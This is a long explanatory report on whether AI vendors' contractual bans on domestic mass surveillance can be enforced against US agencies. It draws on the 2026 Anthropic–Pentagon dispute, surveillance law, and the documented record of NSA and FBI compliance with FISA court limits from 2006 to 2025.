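# Can contractual limits on AI for domestic surveillance be enforced?

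## What enforcing a limit requires, and who is already bound by what

Some companies that make AI models sell them to the US government on condition that nobody uses them for mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 that condition set off a public dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025). The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. On February 26 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Amodei 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). The next day the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, and President Trump told every federal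 agency to stop using its products. Within hours Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal that, by OpenAI's account, contains similar limits.

In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argues that private agreements now set rules that ought to come from statutes, even though they bind only the parties that signed them. She calls this regulation by contract, and she doubts that anyone can enforce such rules. Knowing what already binds the agencies helps in judging whether she is right.

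### The rules already in place

Surveillance law applies to the agencies whether or not a contract mentions it. The table lists the rules from hardest to easiest to change.

| Rule | Who can change it | Who supervises |
|--|--|--|
| Fourth Amendment to the Constitution | Congress and the states, by amendment; judges, by reading it differently | Courts, when somebody brings a case |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) | Congress | The FISA court and committees of Congress |
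| Executive Order 12333 | The president | The attorney general and the director of national intelligence |
| Pentagon Manual 5240.01 | The secretary of defense, with the attorney general's approval | The Pentagon's own intelligence overseers |

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Its reach is least settled for data that an agency already holds, which is where a language model would do most of its work. In February 2025 a federal district court ruled in *Hasbajrami* that the Constitution requires a warrant to search a large store of intercepted messages that the government already held. It was the first court to do so, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and in March 2026 the case was before an appeals court for the second time. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, presents the contrary view that the government needs no warrant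 to read what it lawfully owns, just as the FBI needs none to get a suspect's tax returns from the tax authority. The secret court that supervises this surveillance has sided with that view four times. If that view prevails, the Fourth Amendment will do little to restrain how agencies analyze data after collecting it.

FISA is the main statute. Congress passed it in 1978, after a Senate inquiry, the Church Committee, found that the executive branch had persistently watched people in the United States without warrants because of their political views. The act's original provisions require the government to get an order for each target from a special court, the FISA court, by showing probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, dropped the individual orders for foreigners abroad. It relies on yearly certification instead, as the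 Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write procedures for choosing targets and for handling and searching the collected communications. The court then either orders corrections or approves the package for up to a year. The collection also includes Americans' messages and calls to foreign targets. An agency can later search it for an American by name, number or address, which is known as a US-person query.

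Congress let Section 702 of FISA expire on June 12, 2026. Collection continues because the law keeps existing court orders in force until they run out on March 17, 2027, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. After that, the government must return to individual orders unless Congress acts. In June, two Senate committee chairs urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap, and in late November Congress was still arguing over whether a renewal should require warrants for searches. A contract that defines forbidden surveillance by reference to FISA therefore relies on a law that may be quite different in a year.

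The statute has not always constrained the government. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration collected communications in bulk outside FISA because it thought the act's procedures were too burdensome, and it claimed other legal authority for doing so. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the administration asked the FISA court for approval only after the program came to light in 2005. Congress later rewrote the law to allow much of what the administration wanted.

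Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, covers intelligence work that FISA doesn't cover, much of it abroad. According to the CIA's *Executive Order 12333 United States Intelligence Activities*, agencies may collect, keep or share information about US persons (citizens, lawful permanent residents, and US companies and associations) only under procedures that the head of the agency or department writes and the attorney general approves. Presidents amended the order in 2003, 2004 and 2008 without needing a vote in Congress. The American Civil Liberties Union told The Intercept (2014) that programs under the order face essentially no oversight from Congress or the courts. The ACLU is an advocacy group, and agencies must by law keep the congressional intelligence committees informed, but no judge approves the procedures in advance.

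At the Pentagon, which includes the National Security Agency (NSA), those procedures are Manual 5240.01. Pellerin (2016), in *DoD Releases Update of Manual Governing Defense Intelligence Activities*, traces them to 1982. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of manuals, showed the 2016 version still in force in July 2026, with no changes recorded. An internal overseer checks compliance. Under a directive described in the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD* (2017), the overseer is supposed to have "complete and unrestricted access" to intelligence programs, however secret, but works for the department that wrote the rules and now buys the models.

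Congress is the obvious outside check, but the executive branch has been tightening control over the information it receives. Axios' *Hegseth* (2025) reports that Pentagon staff have needed approval to deal with Congress since a memo of October 2025, though the department's spokesman said the change was internal and would not affect how Congress gets information. A White House order of November 2026 requires contractors to report requests from Congress and withhold whatever the administration deems privileged, or risk losing their contracts, according to Wakeman's *White House sets limits on contractors' contacts with Congress* (2026). A vendor that learned of a misuse could therefore find it hard to tell a committee about it, even if the committee asked.

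Few of these rules specifically address AI. Agencies may buy Americans' location records from data brokers without a warrant, and a capable model can combine such data into a detailed picture of a person's life. In Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem*, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment says that AI supercharges an old worry about surveillance beyond legal mandates and that the rules need updating. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, says the department has enough policy on AI and autonomous weapons to avoid a vacuum, and attributes the dispute with Anthropic to personalities and politics. A contract that repeats the law forbids nothing new, but it may give the law another enforcer. If a contract forbids something the law allows, the vendor may be the only party with any reason to insist on that limit.

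### How a model reaches a classified user

A classified deployment is a model running on a government network for secret information, cut off from the public internet and open only to people with clearances. A vendor can usually see how customers use its model through its own servers, but it does not automatically have that visibility on a classified network. How the model was supplied to the government determines what the vendor can see and whose promises it can enforce.

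The vendor can contract directly with the government. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year prototype agreement worth up to $200 million. It was an other transaction agreement, a contract outside the standard procurement rules. Tillipman notes that under such an agreement the vendor has only the dispute procedures and termination rights it negotiated.

A model can also run in a cloud data center cleared for government work. OpenAI says its Pentagon deployment is cloud-only, that its own cleared staff stay involved, and that it keeps control of its safety stack, which includes the model's trained refusals and the filters and monitoring around it. If another company owns the servers, the vendor also needs that company's cooperation to enforce its limits.

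A model may also reach the government through an integrator, a contractor whose platform carries the model to the user, as Palantir's Maven Smart System carries Anthropic's Claude on classified networks. The vendor's restrictions may then be in a commercial agreement with the integrator, while the government's rights are in a different contract that the vendor never signed. Claude reached the Pentagon both through Palantir and under Anthropic's own agreement, so the same ban could be enforceable on one path and unenforceable on the other. OpenAI has not said which type of contract it holds. Tillipman argues that without knowing the contract structure, outsiders cannot tell whether the announced red lines are enforceable at all.

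### Five conditions

An office that buys a 100-seat software license accepts a limit on use, and this ordinary arrangement shows what makes such a limit work.

1. The words must cover the conduct. If the license never defines a seat, three shifts of staff can share one login and the customer can count them as one person.
2. Someone on the enforcing side must be able to see the conduct. The program can report each login to the vendor, or the contract can include an audit right, which lets the vendor inspect the customer's logs and systems.
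3. Someone other than the user must judge. When the two sides disagree over what a seat is, a court or an arbitrator settles it.
4. The enforcer needs the power to stop the use. A license server that refuses the 101st login has it. A claim for damages, payable two years later, puts a price on the breach and leaves it running in the meantime.
5. The enforcer must be able to bear the cost. A small vendor that earns half its revenue from this one office may decide not to count the logins.

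Ordinary commerce provides most of this by default, but Tillipman's analysis suggests that a vendor can count on little of it in a classified deployment. The government is the first interpreter of what is lawful, and often the only one while an operation is under way. Under standard procurement law, a contractor that objects must usually keep performing and seek money afterwards. The vendor can try to withdraw the product, but by then the use it objected to has taken place. Refusing can also be expensive. Anthropic lost its federal business within a day or so of saying no, and went to court.

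Meeting one condition can partly make up for not meeting another. The license server both monitors use and stops it, and the office will need a judge only if it disputes the count. OpenAI is trying to do the same with its safety stack, which Tillipman thinks may be the most meaningful protection on offer. She also points out that it is unsettled which term would prevail if the stack blocked something that "any lawful use" would permit.

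The FISA court does fairly well by this test. It applies a statute, sits outside the executive branch, can withhold approval, and has judges with life tenure. But it has trouble detecting breaches, because it hears only from the government when it reviews applications and learns of most breaches from the agencies' own reports. Executive Order 12333 does worse, since the attorney general who approves the procedures serves the president whose agencies must follow them. A vendor, like the court, is separate from the agencies, but it lacks the court's authority and risks losing a customer if it enforces a limit.

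### What the evidence can show

The richest evidence comes from declassified FISA court opinions and inspectors' reports, which describe recorded breaches of the rules on collecting, searching or sharing intelligence ("compliance incidents"). These documents show how agencies treat limits that a judge oversees, but they are released late and with parts blacked out. The FISA court reportedly approved the current Section 702 certification in March 2026. The leaders of the Senate intelligence committee asked for the order to be published within 15 days, in a letter entered in the Congressional Record on April 30, but it had apparently still not been published by late June.

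Other evidence bears on other conditions. Disclosures about purchased data show what agencies consider lawful when no judge has to agree. Contract texts, as far as the companies have released them, establish what the wording covers but not how the parties behave. Case law on remedies shows what a vendor could win in theory. The litigation between Anthropic and the Pentagon is direct evidence of the consequences of holding to a limit, though it is a single case under a single administration. Companies have cut off government customers elsewhere, which shows that a vendor can act, but mostly in settings where it could find out what the customer was doing. Technical documents show which controls engineers could build into a secret network, but provide much less evidence of which ones they have built.

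Almost none of the compliance record concerns an AI vendor's terms, so we have to infer how an agency would treat a company's rules from how the NSA or the FBI treated a court's. That inference could overestimate or underestimate the agency's compliance.

Agencies might treat a contract worse than they have treated the court. They must report to the court and get its approval every year, but they have neither duty to a vendor unless the contract creates it. The technology may also make rules that once worked less effective. Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that using language models in foreign intelligence weakens safeguards for Americans. This could happen because a rule that restricts searches by an American's name would do little to stop a model from reading the whole collection and bringing up that American unasked.

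There are also reasons to expect better compliance with a vendor's limits. The number of recorded incidents depends partly on how hard somebody looked, so the agencies with the most incidents on record are not necessarily the worst behaved. Court-approved procedures are complicated, which leads people to break them by accident, whereas a vendor's ban can be a single unqualified sentence backed by a software block. A vendor also controls the next version of the model, which gives it leverage that no court has. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees in the week after the deal that he hoped the quality of its models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". But he expected at least one competitor, probably Elon Musk's xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

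## Court records of the NSA's compliance, 2006 to 2019

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISA court) has set binding limits on some of the NSA's largest programs. Its declassified opinions describe in detail how the agency broke several of those limits.

### The phone records, 2006 to 2009

On May 24, 2006, the court first allowed the NSA to collect call records in bulk. The agency received daily files showing which numbers had called which, but not what anyone said. Nearly all the records concerned people the FBI was not investigating, so the government proposed a restriction, which the court made binding. Analysts could search the archive only with a phone number for which there was a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to particular terrorist groups.

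The NSA broke this rule from the start. It kept an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts, and each day a computer compared the list with the incoming call records and flagged any matches. Judge Reggie Walton wrote in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009) that on January 15, 2009 the list held 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935, about 11 percent, met the standard. Since August 2006 the agency had told the court that it added a foreign number to the list only after checking that it qualified. The totals in its reports were also wrong because, according to the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009), they came from a different table, which recorded the numbers that had passed the check.

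Justice Department lawyers learned of the breach almost by chance, when the alert list came up at an NSA briefing about the program on January 9, 2009. They e-mailed the agency the same day to ask whether they had understood correctly. The NSA largely confirmed that they had on January 14, and the department notified the court on January 15. By then the daily comparisons had gone on for two years and eight months. The NSA's lawyers had approved the procedure in May 2006 and had not seen the unqualified numbers as a problem that needed much analysis.

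The court had restricted access to "archived" data. The NSA explained that some officials took this to mean data already stored in certain NSA databases, so they thought the rule did not cover the incoming stream. Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity". Because the NSA decided when to archive the records, the reading would also have let it decide when the rule applied. The agency had relied on this interpretation through more than two years of renewals without asking the court whether it was right. A vendor whose contract leaves a word like "surveillance" or "analysis" undefined should expect an agency to interpret it at least as loosely.

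An NSA lawyer wrote the false description of the list in a draft and asked colleagues to make sure that everything in the draft was "absolutely true". Nobody corrected the description, and later reports repeated it. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told the court that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system.

More breaches came to light during the court's review. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts had unknowingly searched the phone records using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. The NSA retrained its analysts and changed the software so that they had to deliberately switch on access to these records. One analyst failed to install the new version and ran five more unchecked numbers. Two others then ran 280 unchecked numbers after the fix was fully in place. In February 2009 an engineering review found a second automated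 tool that had been searching the records with unapproved numbers since May 2006.

Walton concluded that the court's main safeguard had "never functioned effectively". He still let the NSA keep collecting records, because officials had sworn that the program was vital to national security and because earlier judges had found it lawful if the agency followed the rules. He barred analysts from searching the records for intelligence unless the court approved the request first or a life was in imminent danger. He also asked for better evidence of the program's value. In nearly three years it had produced 275 reports to the FBI, and the government could cite three preliminary investigations that resulted from them.

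The restriction lasted for months. In July, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Primary Order* (2009) still required the government to ask permission to search with particular numbers. According to a summary by Homan (2014), the court was letting trained NSA staff share search results among themselves by October 30, but problems with the rules continued in the next round of the case.

### Bundled internet messages, 2008 to 2011

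The next breach concerned Section 702, which allows the NSA to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. Most of the internet messages the agency collects under Section 702 come from service providers. In 2011, about 9 percent came from "upstream" collection, in which the NSA intercepts traffic as it crosses the internet's main cables. The equipment searched for a target's identifier, such as an email address, anywhere in the traffic, so it also caught messages that merely mentioned the identifier. Officials called this "about" collection.

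The statute forbids the NSA to intentionally acquire a message when it knows at the time that the sender and all the recipients are in the United States. The government had led the court to believe that the equipment picked out individual messages and would acquire domestic ones only in theory. On May 2, 2011, it sent the court a letter, titled a "clarification", explaining that the equipment took whole "transactions", which could each contain many separate messages, most of them unrelated to the target. The NSA had been collecting these transactions since before the court first approved the program in 2008.

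Judge John Bates asked how many purely domestic messages the NSA's upstream collection included. Until then, the government had maintained that the NSA had never found one there. NSA staff then read a random sample of 50,440 transactions from the 13.25 million collected in six months. The sample included 5,081 bundles of messages, ten of which contained at least one wholly domestic message. That implies between 2,000 and 10,000 such bundles a year, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of October 3, 2011.

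The staff had not checked the single messages, which made up 90 percent of the sample. When the court raised this, the NSA gave no estimate but said that domestic messages should be no more common there than among the bundles. Bates therefore calculated an upper limit himself. Ten of the 5,081 bundles, or 0.197 percent, had contained domestic messages. Applying that rate to roughly 11.9 million single messages gave about 23,000 in six months, or as many as 46,000 a year. The court had to ask twice before it could make this estimate. The estimate is rough because it rests on only ten hits, but it raised the accepted figure from zero to tens of thousands.

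Bates noted that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major collection program. The first concerned the phone records, and the second concerned a program, begun in 2004, that collected data about internet messages, such as who was writing to whom. Nearly every record that program produced contained some data the court had not authorized, despite the government's repeated assurances to the contrary. The NSA completed a full review of the program in August 2009 and detected the problem only afterward.

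The government argued that it had collected the domestic messages unintentionally, because it did not want them and used technical filters to keep them out. Bates rejected this argument, writing that the equipment, including the filters, was working exactly as the NSA had set it up to work. Once the agency knew that its method would bring in tens of thousands of domestic messages, it was collecting them knowingly, and the law ordinarily treats a consequence as intended when someone knows it is substantially certain.

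The NSA still won on that part of the statute, because the ban covers only messages that the agency knows to be domestic when it collects them, and it could not identify those messages with its equipment. Bates found that the NSA had "circumvented the spirit" of the law while complying with its wording. A contract clause that forbids only knowing or intentional surveillance of Americans could fail in the same way, since a user who cannot tell whose data a system is collecting is not knowingly collecting Americans' data.

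The government lost on how it handled the messages after collecting them. It proposed to keep most of the bundles for at least five years, unmarked, so each analyst who opened one would have to spot any American messages afresh. Bates held that this violated both FISA and the Fourth Amendment. He gave the government 30 days to correct the rules or stop collecting the problem bundles. Collection continued in the meantime, as it had in the five months since the letter. According to a later opinion of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, new rules took effect on October 31. They restricted access to the riskiest material, cut the retention period to two years, and banned analysts from searching upstream data with an American's name, e-mail address or other identifier.

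### The forbidden searches, 2011 to 2017

Analysts broke that ban too. The NSA's inspector general found prohibited searches in the first three months of 2015, even though the review covered only some of the agency's systems and only identifiers of certain Americans who were already surveillance targets. Other reviews suggested that the problem was widespread in every period they covered. The number of searches is blacked out in the declassified version of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2017).

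The government did not mention the reviews at the court's October 4, 2016 hearing on the yearly renewal of Section 702. On October 24, two days before the court's deadline for a decision, officials disclosed orally that the searches had been far more frequent than the court knew. Judge Rosemary Collyer attributed the omission at the hearing to an institutional "lack of candor" at the NSA and called the matter "a very serious Fourth Amendment issue".

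The NSA mainly blamed human error, but the design of its software contributed. Some tools searched several databases at once and included the upstream data unless the analyst remembered to exclude it. Collyer thought it would have been safer to make analysts opt in. The reviews also left out systems that did not feed into the NSA's tool for auditing searches. The agency had promised to keep certain searches out of upstream data, but in March 2017, nearly five months after the first disclosure, it was still trying to list every system that stored the data and every tool that could search it.

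NSA analysts needed internal approval before using an American's identifier to search any Section 702 data. Analysts using one tool had been breaking this requirement since about 2012. The NSA checked searches from November 2015 to May 2016 that used the identifiers of Americans it was already targeting under other parts of FISA, and estimated that 85 percent broke the rules. The sample was narrow and included repeated searches for the same people, so the estimate does not apply to the agency's searches in general.

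Collyer postponed her decision twice, the second time for about a month less than the government had asked. The previous year's approvals stayed in force, so the delay did not interrupt collection, but it gave the NSA a reason to settle the matter. In March 2017 the agency ended all "about" collection under Section 702, after which it could collect only messages to or from a target. It also agreed to destroy the raw upstream internet data it had collected up to March 17, though it could keep intelligence reports and some other records drawn from that data.

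This was the largest concession in the record, and the NSA made it without being ordered to. But the journalist Marcy Wheeler pointed out in *The NSA's 12-Year Struggle to Follow the Law* that the agency would still do a great deal of "about" collection overseas. In the same decision, Collyer also lifted the ban that the analysts had been breaking. Her reasoning was sound enough, because the NSA would no longer collect the messages that had made the ban necessary. Still, the NSA could now run searches that had been violations a month earlier, subject to internal approval and a written justification.

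### The deleted call records, 2015 to 2019

Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in 2015, after the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about the program. Phone companies would now keep the records, and the NSA would obtain the results of particular queries (Firstpost, *NSA is deleting more than 685 million call records obtained since 2015*). In principle this was a stronger limit, because the companies held the data until the NSA requested it under a court order.

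The collection of call records under the new law failed at the point where the companies handed them over. Early in 2018, NSA analysts noticed "technical irregularities" in the records they were receiving, some of which the agency had no authority to have. On May 23 the agency began deleting every call record it had acquired under the law, going back three years, and on June 28 it announced this publicly (NSA, 2018). It deleted everything because it could not separate the bad records from the good, according to Lawfare. For the same reason, it is hard to say when the problem began.

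*NSA deletes phone records, citing 'technical irregularities'* (George, Associated Press) reported that the agency said it had dealt with the root cause. Others were less sure that the program had a future. In August 2019 Dan Coats, then the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the NSA had suspended the program, which officials had once called vital, after weighing its intelligence value against its cost and compliance problems. The court did not force the closure; the agency decided that the records were not worth the trouble of following the rules.

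### Error, intent and volume

The NSA's compliance drew the most attention in August 2013, when the *Washington Post* published an internal audit from Snowden's documents. The audit counted 2,776 compliance incidents in the year to March 2012 at the agency's headquarters and other sites around Washington. The NSA had a serious defense. It replied that most of the incidents were unintentional and that its own staff had found and recorded them. Its compliance director, John DeLong, said the agency ran about 20 million searches a month, which works out to about one incident for every 86,000 searches.

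Judges have accepted much of this reasoning. Collyer held in 2017 that the test was "reasonableness, not perfection". She expected some mistakes in a program that involved thousands of separate targeting decisions. She approved the NSA's procedures largely because staff inside the agencies, the Justice Department and the intelligence director's office checked them extensively and generally fixed problems.

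The record mostly supports the agency on the motives of individuals. When Walton asked in 2009 whether he should punish anybody, the Department of Justice answered that criminal contempt requires a willful violation and that nobody at the NSA had set out to disobey or deceive the court. Walton's order penalized no one. The department's account fits the 31 analysts who did not know what they were searching and the lawyer who asked colleagues to check his draft. Few cases of deliberate misuse are known. In September 2013 the NSA's inspector general, George Ellard, told Senator Charles Grassley of 12 substantiated cases since 2003.

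The defense is weaker for the agency as a whole. The NSA told Walton that the alert list had seemed unremarkable because the agency handled its other intelligence similarly. Walton replied that, if so, the cause was a decision to treat the phone records like other data, to which the court's rules did not apply, rather than a misunderstanding about a word. The EFF (2018), a digital rights group that has long opposed these programs, complains that the NSA keeps blaming technical problems supposedly beyond its control. That complaint is too harsh on the 2018 episode, where the faulty data came from the phone companies, but it fits 2011 rather well, when the government blamed a "failure" of its technical means even though the equipment was working as designed.

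A limit is no easier to enforce when violations are unintentional, because the threat of a penalty does little to deter an analyst who does not know which database they are searching. Default settings, access controls and logs matter more in such cases, and the NSA had to add all of these to existing systems.

Self-reporting deserves some credit, since the court learned of each of these breaches from the government. But *FISA Violations*, a paper critical of the agencies, points out that the court could not check the reports for itself. The reports were also often late. Collyer complained about a notice that arrived eleven months late, a delay the government attributed partly to the NSA's work on a remedy. The most important disclosures of 2011 and 2016 both came while the court was deciding whether to renew Section 702. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that an agency discloses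 more when it faces a deadline with something at stake than when it has only a standing duty to report.

The argument from volume is the weakest of the three. A count of incidents includes only those that somebody noticed, and before 2011 the NSA's count of domestic messages in its upstream collection was zero. One reported incident can also cover many violations. The government first reported the alert list to the court as a single compliance incident, though it involved daily breaches over 32 months and thousands of unapproved numbers. Rates depend just as heavily on the denominator. The NSA could report one incident per 86,000 searches overall and an 85 percent failure rate in one tool. When the government told Bates that the domestic messages were few compared with the 26.5 million transactions it collected upstream each year, he agreed that they were relatively few but added that tens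 of thousands was still "a very large number" of private communications.

| Breach | Who detected it | How long it had run |
|--|--|--|
| Alert list compared with phone records | Justice Department lawyers, at an NSA briefing | 2 years 8 months |
| Second automated tool searching phone records | NSA engineering review | 2 years 9 months |
| Unauthorized data in the internet records program | The NSA, after it had completed a review of the program | About 5 years |
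| Domestic messages in upstream collection | The government disclosed the method; NSA staff found the messages after the court's questions | More than 2 years 6 months |
| Forbidden searches of upstream data | NSA inspector general and compliance office | At least 1 year 9 months before the court learned its extent |
| Call records received without authority | NSA analysts | Unknown; the deletion covered 3 years |

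## The FBI's searches for Americans' data, 2017 to 2026

Between 2019 and 2024 the FBI repeatedly changed the controls on its searches of Section 702 data, while the government counted those searches and sampled them for errors. This record is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of which controls change behavior, but several changes came within months of one another, so their effects are hard to separate.

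The FBI holds only part of the Section 702 collection. In 2024 it received the communications of about 3.7 percent of the government's foreign targets, those relevant to its full national security investigations. Its staff may run US-person queries on this material without a warrant.

### How an agent runs a search

A US-person query has to meet a three-part standard: the agent must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search is reasonably likely to find some, and design the search to avoid bringing in unnecessary material. For example, if an agent investigating a foreign hacking group learns that a member has been e-mailing an engineer in Ohio, the agent can probably search for the engineer's e-mail address. Searching for everybody at the engineer's company, in case something turns up, would violate the standard.

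The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) describes the steps as they stood in 2025:

1. The agent fills in a form explaining the search and gets an FBI lawyer's approval. An agent who reasonably believes that the search could help avert a threat to life or serious injury can skip this step.
2. In the database, the agent chooses to include Section 702 data, which the software otherwise leaves out.
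3. The agent marks whether the search term identifies a US person and whether that person falls into a sensitive category. Searches for elected officials, candidates or journalists also need approval from the FBI's deputy director.
4. The agent types in the facts that justify the search, the lawyer's name and the date of approval. Only then will the software run the search. It blocks any search whose sole stated purpose is to find evidence of a crime.
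5. Every week the FBI sends its search logs to the Justice Department's National Security Division. Lawyers there check every search that the agent marked as a US-person query, and they must report violations to the FISA court.

In 2017 the FBI had the standard and the outside audits, which covered only samples, but almost none of the rest.

### Rules without controls, 2016 to 2021

In the first years of Section 702, the division's audits found no significant problems with the FBI's searches. From about 2016, they found a growing number of improper searches. Some staff fundamentally misunderstood the standard, and the software let them repeat a mistake on a large scale. In a "batch job", an agent could search for a long list of people at once with one justification for all of them, such as checking whether the FBI held anything damaging about anyone on the list.

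On October 18, 2018, the FISA court ruled that these repeated violations made the FBI's search procedures, as the bureau applied them, inconsistent with both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The court also objected that the FBI, unlike the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center, did not require staff to write down why they were searching for an American. The government appealed, partly over whether the FBI had to keep records that distinguished searches about Americans from other searches. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review upheld the decision in part.

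In 2019 the FBI changed its systems to require staff to label each search term. When a search was about an American, the software hid any Section 702 content in the results until the user gave a reason. Users could pick that reason from a menu, and the FISA court later questioned whether doing so produced the written statement of facts that the rules required.

In 2020 and 2021, FBI staff continued to search improperly for data on people arrested during the summer 2020 protests, suspects in the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. An encyclopedia article, *FBI Section 702 query violations*, reports more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022. Auditors could examine only a fraction of all searches, so the true number may be higher.

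Many agents did not know that they were searching Section 702 data. The software included it unless they opted out, much as the NSA's tools had done with its upstream data. FBI staff told the inspector general that the bureau had chosen this default so that nobody would miss a warning of an attack.

Since 2018 the law had also required the FBI to get a court order before opening the results of certain searches made only to find evidence of a crime. By September 2021 the FBI had never applied for one, though the Justice Department had reported several violations of the requirement. The department also told the court that the FBI had run no such searches about Americans in a three-month period, which the court found hard to believe.

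In an opinion of April 21, 2022, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court examined these failures and the government's response. It concluded that the FBI's procedures, as written and as the bureau was likely to apply them, met the statute's requirements. The public learned the scale of the violations when the government released the opinion in May 2023, 13 months later.

### The new controls and the yearly counts

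In November 2020 the court wrote that the FBI's violations seemed more pervasive than it had believed. In April 2021 Attorney General Merrick Garland ordered the bureau to fix systemic errors, and the deputy attorney general then directed changes to its systems. By June the FBI had begun to exclude Section 702 data from searches by default, two years and eight months after the court's first adverse ruling.

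More controls followed, and Congress wrote many of them into law in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which renewed Section 702 for two years on April 20, 2024. The act also required approval for every US-person query and an audit of each one within 180 days. A proposal to require a warrant had failed in the House in a 212-212 tie.

The table lists the main changes alongside the counts from the intelligence community's transparency reports, which cover years running from December to November. The 2025 figure comes from an FBI letter to two senators, reported in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026).

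| Year to November | US-person queries | Main controls introduced |
|--|--|--|
| 2020 | 852,894 | None; the 2019 labels and menu of reasons were already in use |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Section 702 data excluded by default; lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more; typed reasons instead of a menu |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Compulsory yearly training; deputy director's approval for many sensitive searches |
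| 2023 | 57,094 | Escalating penalties for negligence; lawyer's approval for all batches; reasons typed before the search runs |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Lawyer's approval for every US-person query; near-total ban on searches only for evidence of a crime |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Revised training |

Older reports gave higher figures because the government used to count every search. It now counts a term only once even if several agents search for it, so the count is closer to the number of people searched for. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* puts the old totals at up to 3.4 million for 2021 and around 200,000 for 2022.

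The new counting method lowers the totals but does not explain the fall in searches between 2021 and 2022, which was about 94 percent on the old count and 96 percent on the new one. Between 2022 and 2023, searches fell by 52 percent when both years are counted the same way. Comparing the old figure of 200,000 for 2022 with the new figure of 57,094 for 2023 would wrongly suggest a fall of more than 70 percent.

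The 2021 total is also a poor baseline because most of that year's increase came from batch jobs in a single investigation of foreign hackers trying to break into American infrastructure. Searches still fell by 86 percent from 2020 to 2022.

### Which changes mattered

The change of default probably did the most to reduce the number of searches. Most of the fall came soon after it, and an agent who forgot about the setting no longer searched the data. In April 2022 the FISA court wrote that the new default was the only apparent explanation for the steep decline it had seen. The court may have given the default too much credit, because it was comparing a quarter after the change with one earlier in 2021, and the hacking investigation's batch jobs had run in the first half of that year.

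The evidence for the batch rule is more direct. Auditors traced tens of thousands of improper searches to batch jobs between 2019 and 2021. They also reviewed every batch job run after September 2023, when each one needed a lawyer's approval, and found two searches that failed the standard. The rule also discouraged people from using the tool. The FBI ran 51 batch jobs in the spring of 2022 and none in the winter of 2023 to 2024.

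The error rate fell along with the number of searches. An FBI audit office checked samples from before and after the changes of mid-2021 and found that compliance with the standard had risen from 82 to 96 percent. Its samples included data collected under other parts of FISA. The National Security Division found that 9.4 percent of the searches it reviewed in 2021 failed the standard, then 3.1 percent in 2022 and less than 1 percent in the year after the 2024 act. The rates reported in successive FISA court opinions did not fall steadily. They were 1.8 percent in April 2023, 4.2 percent in April 2024 and 1.1 percent in September 2024. Auditors visited different offices each time, and one careless person can change the rate considerably. In one set of reviews, a single employee who was searching for spam accounted for 43 of 149 violations.

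From late 2021, FBI agents had to type a reason for a search before opening its results, but some found ways to read the results without entering one. In September 2023, the FBI began requiring the reason before the search was run, which closed off those workarounds.

The fear of losing Section 702 could also explain some of the fall. The law was due to expire at the end of 2023, and the FBI introduced its penalties that June, after Congress questioned whether it ever held anyone accountable. But the change of default came two and a half years before the deadline. And if the FBI had been holding back only until Congress renewed the law, searches should have rebounded strongly after April 2024. They rose by about a third in 2025 but stayed far below their 2023 level. It seems more likely that the FBI's leaders added controls because of the deadline, and that those controls stayed in place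 after it passed.

Personal fear may have mattered more in the later years. The penalties start with suspended access and retraining, which some staff called "FISA jail". The odds of punishment were low, since the FBI judged more than 800 cases between June 2023 and November 2024 and found negligence in only six. Still, several witnesses told the inspector general that colleagues were avoiding searches because of the paperwork, the audits and the risk of discipline. Nobody who ran searches admitted to being reluctant themselves. The causes of the decline have not been studied.

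Some of the searches that agents stopped running may have been useful. FBI and Justice Department officials worried that agents were missing threats, and both organizations encouraged staff to run more searches that met the standard. However, only 38 percent of searches in 2024 and 28 percent in 2025 returned any Section 702 information.

### The 2025 review and its blind spot

Congress had ordered the inspector general to test the 2024 reforms, and the results published in October 2025 were good. In the year after the act, agents ran 9,089 searches they labeled as US-person queries, counting repeats. Auditors found 127 violations. Of these, 68 broke the search standard, mostly because the agent made a typing error or left out an agreed restriction. Only 18 lacked sufficient facts. This pattern suggests that lawyers were stopping most of the badly justified searches beforehand, leaving mainly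 mistakes in carrying out approved ones.

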